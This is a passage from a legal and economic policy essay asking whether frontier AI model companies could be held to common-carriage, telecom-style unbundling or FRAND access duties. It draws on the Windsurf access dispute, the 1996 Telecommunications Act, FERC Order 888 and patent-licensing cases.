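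*Uncommon Carriage* (Reid, 2024) points out that the test is also circular, because if a company is a carrier only while it serves everyone, it can escape the duty by starting to discriminate. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, made a similar complaint about the 2015 net neutrality rules. He said that if providers could opt out by announcing that they filtered content, the rules amounted to a "simple prohibition against false advertising". Under this test, Anthropic could cite its cut-off of Windsurf as evidence that it had never been a carrier.

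A statute could avoid this by covering every company that sells API access to the public. But a company might then close its API and keep the model for its own products. Telecommunications law limits such withdrawals, since a carrier may need the FCC's permission to stop providing a service. A similar rule for AI would heavily burden companies that replace their models every few months.

A second test is whether the business is a monopoly. Officials of both parties have relied on this test, and Yoo has called natural monopoly perhaps the most coherent justification for common carriage. But it does not fit the businesses that have been common carriers. Taxis, inns and trucking companies had the duty despite plenty of competition. Reid also lists concentrated industries, such as eyeglass sellers and candymakers, that have never had it. A monopoly test would also bring back the problem Windsurf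 faced under competition law, since no company has a monopoly on frontier models.

The public-importance test associated with *Munn* excludes too little to be useful. Ray would drop both it and the monopoly test and return to the older law. On that view, a model company is not a carrier, because it transports no people or goods, runs no inn, and has not built its business on a state privilege. A lab that accepted public funding or land for its data centres might come closer to qualifying.

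Sitaraman, who directs the Vanderbilt centre that published *AI Neutrality*, doubts that any single test ever decided the matter. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, says that lawmakers looked for a family resemblance among what he calls networks, platforms and utilities. These businesses tend to supply inputs for many other activities, and to sell services instead of goods. They also usually have at least one feature that weakens competition:

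- Natural monopoly or oligopoly, where one or a few firms can efficiently meet all demand.
- Network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it.
- Functional monopoly, where some customers have only one practical supplier, perhaps because switching is costly.
- Horizontal interconnection, where firms at the same layer must connect with each other, as national postal services do.

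| Criterion | How a frontier model compares |
|---|---|
| Holding out to the public | Largely meets it, through open sign-up and published prices, but large customers negotiate |
| Monopoly | Does not meet it at present |
| Public importance | Meets it, like a great many other products |
| State privilege | Does not clearly meet it |
| Input to other activities | Meets it, since thousands of businesses build on models |
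| Service, not a good | Meets it if customers use an API, but not if they can download the model |
| Natural monopoly or oligopoly | May meet it, given the cost of training and the small number of leading suppliers |
| Network effects | Meets it weakly, since a developer gains little when others use the same model |
| Functional monopoly | Meets it for customers whose hardest tasks need one particular model |
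| Horizontal interconnection | Does not meet it, since models can work without connecting to each other |

A model sold through an API fits Sitaraman's list fairly well, since one of the four features can be enough. But he describes a broad category whose past or present members include blacksmiths who shod horses, slaughterhouses and insurers, so resembling them does not show that a business needs regulating. His account of the law's purposes is more helpful. One was to stop suppliers favouring some business customers over others in a similar position, and Windsurf complained of that kind of favouritism.

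Reid would go further and stop treating common carriage as a coherent field. He separates three questions that people tend to conflate, which are which companies a law covers, what it requires of them, and how far the First Amendment allows it. The answers have varied by industry. Telephone companies, for example, had to justify their prices, while internet providers under the 2024 rules would not have had to. Reid concludes that calling a company a common carrier is usually "little more than a declaration of an intent to regulate".

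Reid seems to be right. Someone who wants Anthropic to serve every toolmaker needs to show what harm its refusals do and which rule would prevent it, and comparing Anthropic to an innkeeper shows neither. But Reid's argument does not count against a duty that Congress designs specifically for models. He says that monopoly power can be a compelling policy reason to impose carriage rules.

Yoo finds that common carriage works best when the product is a commodity, its connections to other products are simple, the technology is uniform and stable, the network is complete, and demand for each firm's output is steady. Frontier models meet perhaps one of these conditions, since the basic exchange through an API is fairly simple. Claude sells for several times the average price of its competitors, so it is hardly a commodity. The technology changes with each release, companies are still building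 the data centres, and market shares have shifted a great deal since 2023.

This is a strong argument against having a regulator set prices for models, because a model might be obsolete before the regulator finished. It is a weaker argument against a ban on discrimination. Windsurf and Cursor wanted the same Claude models at the same time, so a regulator could have compared how they were treated without knowing what Claude should cost. Capacity limits would have been harder to judge. A carrier that ran short could ration capacity, for example in proportion to each customer's past use, but it could not deny one customer capacity because of who was about to acquire that customer.

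### Does a model carry anyone's messages?

A telephone company "merely transmits that which a speaker creates", as the Sixth Circuit put it, but a model composes something new. A programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug is not sending a message to anybody, and no other customer wrote the code that comes back. The model is therefore not a carrier in the ordinary sense of the word. This alone does not rule out a duty to serve, because innkeepers had that duty and they did not carry anything either.

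It does give model companies a constitutional objection that telephone companies lack. If Claude's answers are Anthropic's speech, an order to supply Windsurf might be an order to speak. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls it "wacky" to question "whether words strung together are speech". A Lawfare article argues that American laws aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, but Salib (2024) disagrees. He thinks a model's outputs fit better into categories with weaker protection, such as listening or the use of a loudspeaker, where the government burdens speech only indirectly.

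A court might not need to settle that dispute to uphold an access duty. *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) dealt with Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but first explained that forced access raises a First Amendment issue "if, though only if" the company is engaged in its own expression and the access would alter or disrupt it. A newspaper therefore need not print a politician's reply, and parade organisers need not admit a group whose message they reject. But law schools had to admit military recruiters, because a school is not speaking when it hosts job interviews.

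Windsurf's case looks more like the recruiters'. Even if every word Claude produces is Anthropic's speech, selling Windsurf the same model that Cursor gets would not change any of those words. Anthropic also did not say that it objected to anything Windsurf's users wrote. A law that barred Claude from refusing requests, or required Anthropic to train particular values into it, would be much closer to the newspaper case. An access law has a better chance of surviving if it covers only who may buy the model and on what terms, so that the model refuses the same requests for a new customer as for everyone else.

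The model companies' best reply probably rests on *303 Creative* (2023), in which the Supreme Court sided with a web designer who did not want to make wedding websites for same-sex couples. A model writes new text for each request, so its maker resembles the designer more than it resembles a school lending out interview rooms. The reply would be strong if a lab refused to write advertisements for a political campaign it opposed, and it may matter when a lab refuses military uses. It is weaker in the Windsurf case, because the designer objected to the message she would have had to create, while Anthropic objected to the company that was about to own its customer.

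In her separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform tells a language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model decides what is hateful. One could ask the same about a block of code that nobody at Anthropic has read. Tom McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class…* (2024) that *Moody* treats curation as expressive only when a platform is enforcing its own content guidelines. Even on this narrow reading, a lab that trains its model to follow written principles could claim protection, but again mainly for what the model says, not for its choice of customers.

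A law's purpose also matters. Texas wanted to correct the balance of political views on social media, and the Court held that this was not a valid aim. It also said that the government may protect people's access to information by other means, "like enforcing competition laws". It had earlier let Congress make cable companies carry local television stations because they might otherwise not have survived. A duty meant to keep independent coding tools in business would therefore be easier to defend than one meant to make chatbots politically balanced.

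Calling model companies common carriers would probably add little to that defence. Yoo (2024) argues in *What's in a Name?* that a legislature's label "plays no significant role" in the constitutional analysis. The majority in *Moody* did not discuss common carriage, although Justice Clarence Thomas urged the lower courts to keep considering it.

### A developer's claim and a personal right to AI

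Some writers want a broader guarantee that everyone can use AI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, proposed "treating access to AI as a right" in his 2025 column *To get AI right, it should be a right*. Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, ask whether AI is following earlier technologies that began as a privilege and became a right once people could not take part in society without them. Frazier, in *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, wants Congress to act before that happens, noting that rural Americans waited decades for electricity. He rejects Mark Zuckerberg's proposal to distribute advanced AI by auction because an auction would not guarantee anyone access.

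A carriage duty would not satisfy Frazier either, because it obliges a company to treat its paying customers alike but does nothing for people who cannot pay. A personal right to AI would require somebody, most likely the government, to cover the cost of serving them. American telephone law had separate rules for the two problems. Carriers had to serve customers on equal terms and contribute to a "universal service" fund, which helps pay for service in places and households that would otherwise go without.

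A company can support the personal right to AI access and still refuse to supply developers. A year after Lehane's column, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor. Cursor's users would still have had access to AI, including through OpenAI's own coding agent, so the decision did not conflict with the kind of right Lehane proposed. Such a right could strengthen the largest labs if governments met it by buying everyone a ChatGPT subscription.

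## Opening telephone and power networks: unbundling and wholesale prices

A duty to serve customers alike does not specify what the owner must hand over, how soon, or at what price. The most detailed American attempt to answer these questions is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed to end local telephone monopolies. A 1982 settlement had separated AT&T from its local telephone companies, but the Supreme Court observed in *Verizon v. FCC* (2002) that the separation did nothing to increase competition in local markets.

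The hardest part of a telephone network to duplicate is the loop, the wire from the local exchange to a customer's home. Few companies could afford to lay a second wire to every house before they had any customers, so the Act made the established local companies, or incumbents, share their networks with newcomers.

### The 1996 Act, step by step

*Interconnection* (2011), a section of the U.S. Code, lists an incumbent's duties. It must connect its network to a rival's at any technically feasible point, so that their customers can call each other, and the connection must be at least as good as the one it gives itself. It must unbundle its network, leasing out parts such as loops and switches. It must also give rivals space for their equipment in its exchanges, because a leased loop is useless unless the rival can connect it to equipment. A rival that wants no equipment can buy the incumbent's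 finished service at a wholesale price and resell it. The incumbent must also give public notice of technical changes that would affect other companies' connections.

The FCC decides which parts of the network incumbents must lease. It has to consider whether lacking a part would "impair" a rival's ability to offer its service, which is much easier to show than that the part is indispensable. The FCC also barred incumbents from separating parts that already worked together before leasing them. Otherwise, an incumbent could have obeyed the law by leasing the parts disconnected.

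The next section of the U.S. Code sets out how a rival gets an agreement:

1. The rival sends a request, and both companies must negotiate in good faith. They may agree on terms that depart from the Act's standards, and either can ask the state regulator to mediate.
2. Between the 135th and 160th day after the request, either company can ask the regulator to arbitrate whatever they have not settled. The other has 25 days to respond.
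3. The regulator must decide those issues within nine months of the original request, and it sets any disputed prices.
4. The regulator approves or rejects the whole agreement. If it does nothing for 30 days after an arbitration, or 90 days after a voluntary deal, the agreement takes effect anyway.
5. The regulator publishes the agreement, and any other telephone company can demand the same terms.

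A small newcomer has little to bargain with, but the prospect of arbitration helps it even if it never goes to arbitration, because an incumbent that holds out for terms the regulator will refuse to impose gains only time. The last step lets small companies get the same terms that a large one negotiates, and makes it harder for an incumbent to give better terms to a company it favours.

### Order 888 and the published tariff

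Electricity had a similar problem because many power companies owned both power stations and the lines that carried everyone's electricity. They could keep a cheaper generator from reaching customers, much as Otter Tail had done to its towns. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) addressed this in Order 888, *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996).

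FERC required every company under its authority that ran interstate lines to file a tariff, a public document setting out its services, terms and prices, rather than relying on negotiation. It had already concluded that negotiation imposes delays and costs on customers that the owner never faces when it uses its own lines. It also thought that letting a company sign separate contracts with similar customers allows it to discriminate between them.

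The order then required a power company making a new wholesale sale to book space on its own lines under the same tariff it offered its rivals. The company had to state separate prices for generating and carrying electricity, and learn about spare capacity from the same electronic system its customers used. The staff who ran the lines had to work apart from the staff who sold the power. FERC called this functional unbundling and expected companies to write fair terms because the same terms would apply to them.

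Holding the network owner to the same tariff as its customers works better for service than for price. If customers must wait three weeks for an answer under the tariff, the owner's own traders must wait as long. But a high price costs the owner nothing, because it pays itself, so an access mandate also needs a rule on price.

### Two ways to price access

Suppose an incumbent charges each telephone customer 10 a month. The network costs 4, including a normal return on investment, and retailing (marketing, billing and customer service) costs 3. The remaining 3 is extra profit, which the incumbent can earn because it has no competitors.

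A regulator could set the access price at the cost of the network, which is 4, or at the retail price minus the costs that the incumbent avoids when a rival does the retailing, which is 10 − 3 = 7. The 1996 Act uses the first method for leased parts of the network and the second for finished services that a rival resells. The table shows the effects of both prices, and of a third price of 8 that an incumbent might choose itself, with the retail price held at 10.

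| Access price | Most a rival can spend on retailing and break even | Profit per customer for a rival as efficient as the incumbent | Incumbent's extra profit on a rival's customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (cost-based) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 (retail-minus) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 (incumbent's choice) | 2 | −1 | 4 |

At an access price of 4, a rival that spends 5 on retailing can enter, although the incumbent does the same job for 3. If competition works, that rival will not last long. A rival as efficient as the incumbent can profitably charge anything above 7, and once the retail price falls to 8, the less efficient rival, whose costs total 9, loses money.

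At an access price of 7, a rival makes a profit only if it can do the retailing for less than 3. A rival that spends 2 could charge a little over 9, so customers would pay less. But the incumbent keeps its extra profit of 3 even when it loses the customer, because the access price includes that profit.

Retail-minus pricing thus keeps out inefficient retailers but does very little to lower a monopoly price. Some incumbents wanted leased parts priced by a related method, the efficient component pricing rule, which adds the incumbent's lost retail profit to the cost of the network. In this example it also gives 4 + 3 = 7. The FCC rejected the rule because it, too, takes existing retail prices as given and cannot bring them down.

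One difficulty with cost-based pricing is deciding what "cost" means. The FCC chose forward-looking cost, which disregards what the incumbent actually spent. A state regulator estimates the cost of providing a loop or switch with the most efficient technology now available, assuming the incumbent's exchanges stay where they are, and adds a share of common costs such as overheads. If the incumbent paid 6 for a network that it could now build for 4, the price is 4.

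The incumbents challenged this pricing rule in *Verizon v. FCC*, arguing that nobody would build a network while they could lease one at the lowest possible cost. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in part, was sympathetic and pointed out that companies sharing a facility do not compete over that facility. The majority replied that leasing the loop cheaply may persuade a newcomer to build the rest of its network. In its example, the parts that are hard to duplicate lease for $100 and a switch for $10. A newcomer that can provide its own switch for $7 can enter at a total cost of $107, but if the leased parts cost $110 instead, it may stay out and never build the switch.

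The Supreme Court upheld the FCC's method. It also noted that arbitrated prices usually lasted three or four years, so a company that built something better had time to profit before regulators used its design to cut everyone's prices.

### The margin squeeze

A network owner can obey a duty to deal and still shut out its rivals through the access price. If the owner charges 8 for access and the retail price is 10, an equally efficient rival that spends 3 on retailing loses 1 on every customer. This is a margin squeeze, in which the gap between the retail price and the access price is too small to cover the owner's own retailing costs. The owner's retail arm would also lose 1 per customer if it had to pay 8 for access, but the company as a whole still makes 3.

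The incumbent can get the same result by leaving the access price at 7 and cutting its retail price to 9. A retail-minus rule prevents this only if the regulator promptly lowers the access price to 6. The cost-based access price of 4 would leave an equally efficient rival a profit of 2.

In the table, an incumbent charging 8 earns more from its rivals' customers than from its own. It may still prefer to keep rivals out, because once established they may drive down the retail price or build their own networks.

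European and American courts treat margin squeezes differently. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a margin squeeze by a dominant company can be an abuse in itself, even if no regulation obliges the company to supply its rivals. In *linkLine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a margin-squeeze claim where the supplier had no antitrust duty to deal and its retail price was not predatory. An American company that buys from such a supplier and competes with it therefore depends mostly on regulators.

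### Delay, poor service and separation

A price rule does not remove the owner's motive to shut out rivals, and a low price strengthens it. At an access price of 4, the incumbent earns 3 more from each customer it keeps than from each one it loses to a rival. At 7 it earns the same from both, so it has much less reason to obstruct rivals. If it connects its own customers in three days and a rival's in six weeks, many people will give up on the rival, and the incumbent will not have broken the price rule. A regulator that sets the price that benefits consumers most will therefore also have to do the most to police this kind of discrimination.

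One answer is to measure the service incumbents give their rivals. Regulators in New York and other states required incumbents to report how often they connected rivals' customers on time and how quickly they repaired faults, often alongside the same figures for their own customers. The comparison helps because a storm delays repairs for everyone, so it wouldn't by itself explain a gap between the two groups. Incumbents that fell short had to pay credits to their rivals.

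Measurement is harder when each decision depends on engineering judgement. By 1999 FERC was worried that functional unbundling had left power companies with the same incentives as before. It was often impossible to tell afterwards whether a company had turned away a rival's electricity to help its own traders or to protect the grid. Customers were reluctant to complain because they feared retribution from the company that carried their power, and a later ruling could not restore a lost sale. AMP-Ohio told FERC that it once had to buy power at $4,000 per megawatt-hour when two neighbouring companies each reported that the connection between them was full, in opposite directions, in the same hour. AMP-Ohio could not see how both reports could be true, since the two flows should have cancelled out.

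Moot (2005), in *Whither Order No. 888?*, doubted that discrimination was the main problem. Nobody had measured how common it was, and independent companies had built many new power stations in regions that relied on Order 888 alone. He noticed that complaints tended to arise when lines were congested, and that the rules for measuring and sharing scarce capacity were very unclear. Tougher penalties do not help much if nobody knows what the law requires. This is a good argument for clearer rules, but it does not show that the power companies did not discriminate. Vague rules give an owner room to favour itself, so Moot and FERC may well have been describing the same disputes.

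FERC then encouraged power companies to let independent regional organisations run their lines. The companies could keep owning the lines but would no longer decide whose electricity went through. Many regions did this, but the Southeast, Northwest and Southwest had not by 2005.

Britain tried something in between with BT, its former telephone monopoly. In 2005, facing a competition inquiry that could have led to a breakup, BT agreed to put its local network into a separate division called Openreach. This arrangement, in which the network business has its own management but keeps the same owner, is called functional separation. Openreach had to sell competitors the same main products as it sold BT's own broadband business, at the same prices, through the same ordering systems and on the same timescales. Its managers' bonuses depended on Openreach's results, not BT's. Competitors kept complaining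 that BT's head office controlled Openreach's budget, and in 2017 BT agreed to turn the division into a separate company with its own board, though BT still owns it. Functional separation gives the network's managers less reason to favour BT over its rivals, but BT's shareholders would still profit if they did.

### What carries over to AI models

Equal-service rules would suit AI companies quite well. Under a rule like Order 888's, Claude Code would have to get its models through the same API as independent coding tools, on the same day and with the same usage limits. The service figures would be easier to collect than those for telephone repairs, because computers already log response times, errors and rejected requests. They would have shown how many days Windsurf and Cursor each waited for Claude 4. Even with equal service, however, a lab can still favor its own tool by training its model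 to work especially well with it.

The 1996 Act's timetable would be too slow for disputes over access to AI models. If Windsurf had made a request under the Act on 3 June 2025, when it announced the cut-off, it could not have asked for arbitration until 16 October, and it already had its access back by mid-July. An access duty for model companies would need an interim rule requiring them to maintain supply while the regulator decides.

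Setting prices by cost would be harder still. A copper loop does much the same job for decades, so a regulator can spend most of a year working out its price. Lawrence, then policy director of the U.S. Justice Department's Antitrust Division, notes in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* that telephone companies upgrade their networks once or twice a decade, while OpenAI went from GPT-1 to GPT-4 in five years. Labs now release models much faster. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude 4 in May. A price fixed for three or four years would outlast several generations of models.

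Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, reply that the industry's structure is stable enough to regulate even though the technology is not. They favour equal-access rules, sometimes with price regulation, for chips, cloud computing and models, but concede that such rules are harder to police than structural separation. Their argument supports equal-treatment rules better than price rules.

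Forward-looking cost would also be an odd standard for pricing access to an AI model. Most of the spending is on research and training before the first sale, and a lab can often match last year's model for much less than it cost to create. If the price were based on the most efficient way to build that model today, the company that built it first might never recover its costs.

A margin-squeeze test looks more practical. Suppose a lab sells its coding agent for $100 a month, and the average subscriber's requests would cost $130 at the prices an independent toolmaker pays. The toolmaker could not match the lab's price without losing money, even if it spent nothing on retailing. A regulator could check this from the lab's records without knowing what the model cost to train. The test would detect a lab that overcharged only its competitors, but it would not stop a lab from charging everyone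 too much.

Computing capacity resembles a power line more than a telephone loop. A loop serves one home, so leasing it to a rival takes nothing from anyone else's service. Chips in a data centre serve many customers at once, so during a shortage, giving one customer more leaves less for the others. Moot's complaint about Order 888 therefore has some force here. A model company under an access duty would need a rationing rule in place before a shortage, and the rule would have to cover the company's own coding agent. Without such a rule, a regulator looking into Windsurf's case could have confirmed that Anthropic was short of capacity, but could not have determined whether Windsurf had received its fair share.

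## FRAND licensing: fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

A FRAND duty leaves the two companies to negotiate the price, whereas telephone regulators set access prices themselves. If the companies cannot agree, a court has little more to apply than the phrase "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory". American courts often drop "fair" and write RAND, which means much the same thing.

### Why patent owners make the promise

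Phones and laptops from different makers can share a Wi-Fi network because engineers from many companies agreed on a technical standard. A patent is standard-essential if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. While the engineers are still choosing which inventions to include, a patent owner can't charge much more than the value its invention adds over the next best one. Once manufacturers have built products around the standard, they can't easily switch, and the owner can refuse a licence until they pay far more than that. Lawyers call this hold-up. If many owners do it, the royalties can add up to more than the product is worth, which is known as royalty stacking.

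Standards bodies therefore ask patent owners for a promise in advance. In *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc* (2013), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington described an owner's three choices at the International Telecommunication Union. The owner may license its patent free of charge, promise RAND terms or promise nothing, in which case the standard must leave the invention out. The promise is voluntary. An owner that makes it gets its invention into a great many products, but can no longer refuse a manufacturer that commits to paying a RAND royalty. The court also held that the promise is a contract, which a manufacturer can enforce even though the owner made it to the standards body.

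Manufacturers can exploit the arrangement too. A manufacturer can read a published standard and start selling phones without asking the patent owners. It may then drag out negotiations, a tactic called hold-out, because the worst a court is likely to do is make it pay later what it should have paid earlier. The owner's strongest remedy is an injunction, an order to stop selling, but a company facing a ban on all its phones may agree to almost any royalty, which recreates the problem of hold-up.

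The EU's Court of Justice tried to control both kinds of abuse in *Huawei v. ZTE* (2015). A dominant owner that has promised FRAND terms may seek an injunction if the negotiation goes as follows and the user fails to do its part:

1. The owner tells the user which patent it is infringing and how.
2. The user says that it is willing to take a licence on FRAND terms.
3. The owner makes a specific written offer, stating the royalty and how it calculated it.
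4. The user replies diligently and in good faith, without delaying tactics. If it rejects the offer, it promptly makes a written counter-offer on FRAND terms.
5. If the owner rejects the counter-offer, the user provides security for what it may owe, such as a bank guarantee, covering past use as well.

The companies can also agree to let an independent third party set the royalty. The steps make it harder for either side to stall, but they do not define a FRAND royalty.

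### How courts arrive at a number

In October 2010 Motorola offered Microsoft licences to two groups of patents, one for Wi-Fi and one for the H.264 video standard. For each group it wanted 2.25% of the price of the finished product. Microsoft (2013) calculated in a court filing that this came to $4.50 for the cheapest Xbox and $11.25 or more for a Windows computer.

The judge, James Robart, tried to work out what terms the companies would have agreed if both had negotiated in line with the RAND promise. He asked how much the patents contributed to each standard and how much the standard contributed to Microsoft's products. He then looked for comparable licences. JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Affirms District Court* explains that Motorola's own licences were poor guides because some belonged to wider settlements or were agreed under threat of litigation, and some capped the total payment. Jones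 Day's *Federal Judge Determines RAND Royalty Rate for Standards Essential Patents* (2013) reports that he gave more weight to the much lower rates of patent pools, in which many owners license their patents together.

The judge set the royalty for each Xbox at 0.555 cents for the video patents and 3.471 cents for the Wi-Fi patents. For the cheapest Xbox, Motorola had sought about 800 times as much for video and 130 times as much for Wi-Fi. Motorola had put the yearly payment for the video patents alone at $137 million, whereas the judge's rates for both groups came to about $1.8 million a year, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Judge Sides with Microsoft vs Motorola* (2013).

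Royalty stacking helps explain why the demand looked so unreasonable. Motorola had 15 video patents in the case, and the court had a list of more than 2,400 patents essential to the standard. If every owner had charged as much per patent as Motorola, total royalties would have been 360% of the price of the console.

A jury later found that Motorola had broken its promise and awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, most of it for the cost of moving a distribution centre out of Germany, where Motorola was seeking an injunction. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the verdict in 2015. The case is good evidence that a court can recognise an extreme demand, but weaker evidence that it can find the right price, because Robart's range of reasonable royalties for the video patents ran up to 16.389 cents, almost thirty times the rate he chose.

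Courts can also work from the top down, estimating the total royalty that all the patents in a standard should earn and giving each owner a share. In *Innovatio* (2013), a federal judge in Chicago took the average profit on a Wi-Fi chip, about $1.80, as the total available. He accepted that the most valuable 300 of roughly 3,000 essential patents accounted for 84% of the value, and he treated Innovatio's 19 patents as part of that group. The royalty was therefore $1.80 × 0.84 × 19/300, or about 9.6 cents a chip. This method rules out stacking, but the result depends on the accuracy of the estimates of the total and of each patent's share.

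Judges can look at the same licences and arrive at very different royalties, as they did in *Optis v. Apple*. Optis, which owns patents on 4G mobile technology, sued Apple in London in 2019. Patent licences often state a single lump sum for many patents and several years, so accountants "unpack" them to estimate a royalty per device. The trial judge rejected both sides' accountancy evidence and instead averaged the lump sums in 20 past licences, according to Capacity's *Apple faces 700m patent licence bill in long running uk patent dispute*. He arrived at $5.13 million a year for 11 years, or $56.43 million (Warne, 2025, *Optis v Apple*). In 2025 the Court of Appeal set the rate at $0.15 a device, for a total of $502 million.

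On 2 December 2026 the UK Supreme Court set aside both figures. It held that the Court of Appeal had been wrong to rely on Optis's licence with Google and to say that a patent owner is entitled to the top of a range of FRAND rates, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (2026). The case now goes back to the High Court for a fresh valuation, so the amount Apple owes is still unknown nearly eight years after Optis sued. In a parallel American case, the award went from $506 million to $300 million to nothing, according to ip fray's *Apple’s Texas trial win over Optis has implications for UK Supreme Court* (2026).

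Past licences are hard to compare because they cover different patents and products, and companies sign them in different circumstances, as Business Quarter's *Apple overturns $502m patent licence ruling* (2026) points out. Companies can also disagree about the unit of payment. Optis wanted to derive a percentage of the selling price from its past licences. Apple wanted a fixed sum per device, arguing that iPhones are expensive for reasons unrelated to 4G, according to RPX's *UK Court of Appeal Issues 502M FRAND Judgment in Optis Case*. A top-down estimate of the total royalties on a device can at least serve as a check. Linklaters' *FRAND at the UK Supreme Court* (2026) calculates that the Court of Appeal's rate implied total 4G royalties of about $40 a device, which would be a lot for a cheap phone.

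The Supreme Court also addressed how time limits on claims can reward hold-out. English law usually bars claims more than six years old, so a manufacturer that stalls for long enough might never pay for its earliest sales. The Court of Appeal thought judges setting FRAND terms should disregard this limit. The Supreme Court refused to make that a general rule, although Business Quarter reports that it left the period of past sales in Apple's own case unchanged.

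### Three readings of "non-discriminatory"

On the strictest reading of "non-discriminatory", every customer can demand the best terms that any customer has received. Huawei argued for something like this in *Unwired Planet v. Huawei* (2020), because Unwired Planet had given Samsung a lower rate. The UK Supreme Court disagreed. It read the promise as requiring the patent owner to offer generally available terms that reflect the value of the patents and are not adjusted to the characteristics of a particular licensee, though the owner could still give somebody a better deal. The ruling is close to a looser reading, which allows different prices as long as customers in the same position have the same choices.

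Neither reading covers a company that supplies itself. A third reading requires the owner to offer customers the same terms it gives its own business, much as Order 888 required power companies to take transmission service under their own tariffs.

The readings give quite different results for a model API. Suppose a lab charges $10 per million tokens. It takes 20% off for customers that use more than 10 billion tokens a month and adds 50% for priority service, which moves a customer's requests to the front of the queue.

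| Customer | Tokens a month | Service | Price per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coding tool | 1 billion | Standard | $10 | $10,000 |
| Small legal tool | 1 billion | Priority | $15 | $15,000 |
| Large coding tool | 20 billion | Standard | $8 | $160,000 |
| The lab's own coding agent | 50 billion | Priority | None | None ($600,000 at the listed price of $12) |

If the rule requires one price for all, the small coding tool can demand the $8 price that the large one pays. The lab might respond by ending the discount. A single price of about $8.10 for both would bring in the same revenue. The small tool would pay $1.90 less per million tokens and the large one 10 cents more. The priority charge could probably stay, because it pays for a different service.

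Under the same-menu reading, the discount is lawful if any customer that reaches the threshold gets it. But a lab could set the threshold so that only a startup it has invested in qualifies, which means a court would need to ask what the discount is for. A large customer that commits to steady use may well be cheaper to serve, but a saving of 50 cents per million tokens would not explain a discount of $2. This reading also fits Windsurf's complaint, because OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf is the kind of individual characteristic that should not have affected the terms.

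A lab can satisfy both of these readings and still impose a margin squeeze. Suppose its own agent has 10,000 subscribers who each pay $40 and use 5 million tokens a month. An independent tool of the same size, with the same priority service, would pay the lab $60 for each user's tokens. A court would catch this only under the parity reading, and only if it also tested the lab's retail price.

A court would have to compare contract terms and quality of service as well as list prices. Labs charge different rates for the text a customer sends and the text a model writes, so two tools that use the same number of tokens may be charged different amounts. Negotiated contracts can also include minimum spending or reserved capacity. For quality of service, *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026) proposes comparing response times, errors and refused requests for the lab's own products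 and for outside customers in the same region, at the same load and on the same tier. An auditor might flag a gap of more than 15% in refusals, or in the response times of the slowest requests, if it lasts for a week and the lab has no documented reason. Besanson and Celani accept that a lab's own product may be faster for innocent reasons, such as running close to the model's servers. A court would have to distinguish that advantage from deliberate slowing of outside customers' requests.

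### FRAND without a promise

Model companies have not promised a standards body that they will offer access to their models on FRAND terms. Zapata Sevilla describes the largest technology companies as competing to make their own models the standard, but a company that succeeds takes on no duty to its customers by doing so. A government would have to impose a FRAND duty or obtain a promise in exchange for something else.

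The EU's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to share search data on FRAND terms, and China made Nvidia commit to supplying chips on such terms when it approved a merger. Some proposals for frontier models also include FRAND clauses. Courts have applied existing FRAND promises slightly more broadly. In 2026 the UK Supreme Court let Tesla challenge the rates of Avanci, which runs a 5G patent pool, even though Avanci had given no undertaking to a standards body, according to Solicitors Journal's *Tesla v InterDigital* (2026). But this approach still depends on promises that patent owners made, so it would not help a toolmaker that wants access to Claude.

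The best argument for imposing FRAND terms on a lab is that it may have created the lock-in itself. Besanson and Celani describe a pattern that American enforcement officials have warned about, in which a company offers generous access early on and tightens it once developers depend on the service. This is a form of hold-up, even though no standard is involved. The lab gained from developers' trust, much as a patent owner gains from being included in a standard, so it is not obviously unfair to hold the lab to terms it never formally promised. The strength of the argument depends on how hard it is to switch. A phone maker can't replace 4G, but Windsurf was promoting Gemini as soon as it lost most of its Claude capacity.

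A phone maker in a royalty dispute can keep selling phones while the court decides, so delay tends to hurt the patent owner. In a dispute over access to a model, delay can let the lab win. A toolmaker can't use Claude unless Anthropic, or a cloud company that Anthropic has authorised, runs it, so hold-out is hardly possible. The procedure in *Huawei v. ZTE* would therefore also need an interim supply rule, under which the customer pays a provisional price that the court could correct later.

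For models that a lab already sells, setting that price should be easier than setting a patent royalty, because labs publish their API prices, while patent licences are mostly secret and cover different bundles of patents. Setting a price is harder for a model that a lab keeps for its own products, because no comparable deals exist and a top-down calculation has no total royalty to divide. A court could start from the price of the lab's previous model, say $10 per million tokens, or from a competitor's price. It could also work back from the price of the lab's own subscription. If the lab spends $10 of the $40 on marketing, billing and support, $30 is left for 5 million tokens, or $6 per million. Someone would still have to choose between $6 and $10, because the requirement that the price be "reasonable" doesn't determine which is right.

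A judge is probably the wrong person to set the terms, because litigation is slow. Judge Robart heard eighteen witnesses and wrote 207 pages about two groups of patents, and *Optis v. Apple* has already lasted longer than ChatGPT has been on the market. A regulator that already has the lab's cost and usage records could decide faster. So could an arbitrator who must pick one side's final offer, a rule that also discourages extreme demands like Motorola's.

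## Interoperability orders for phones, messaging apps and search data

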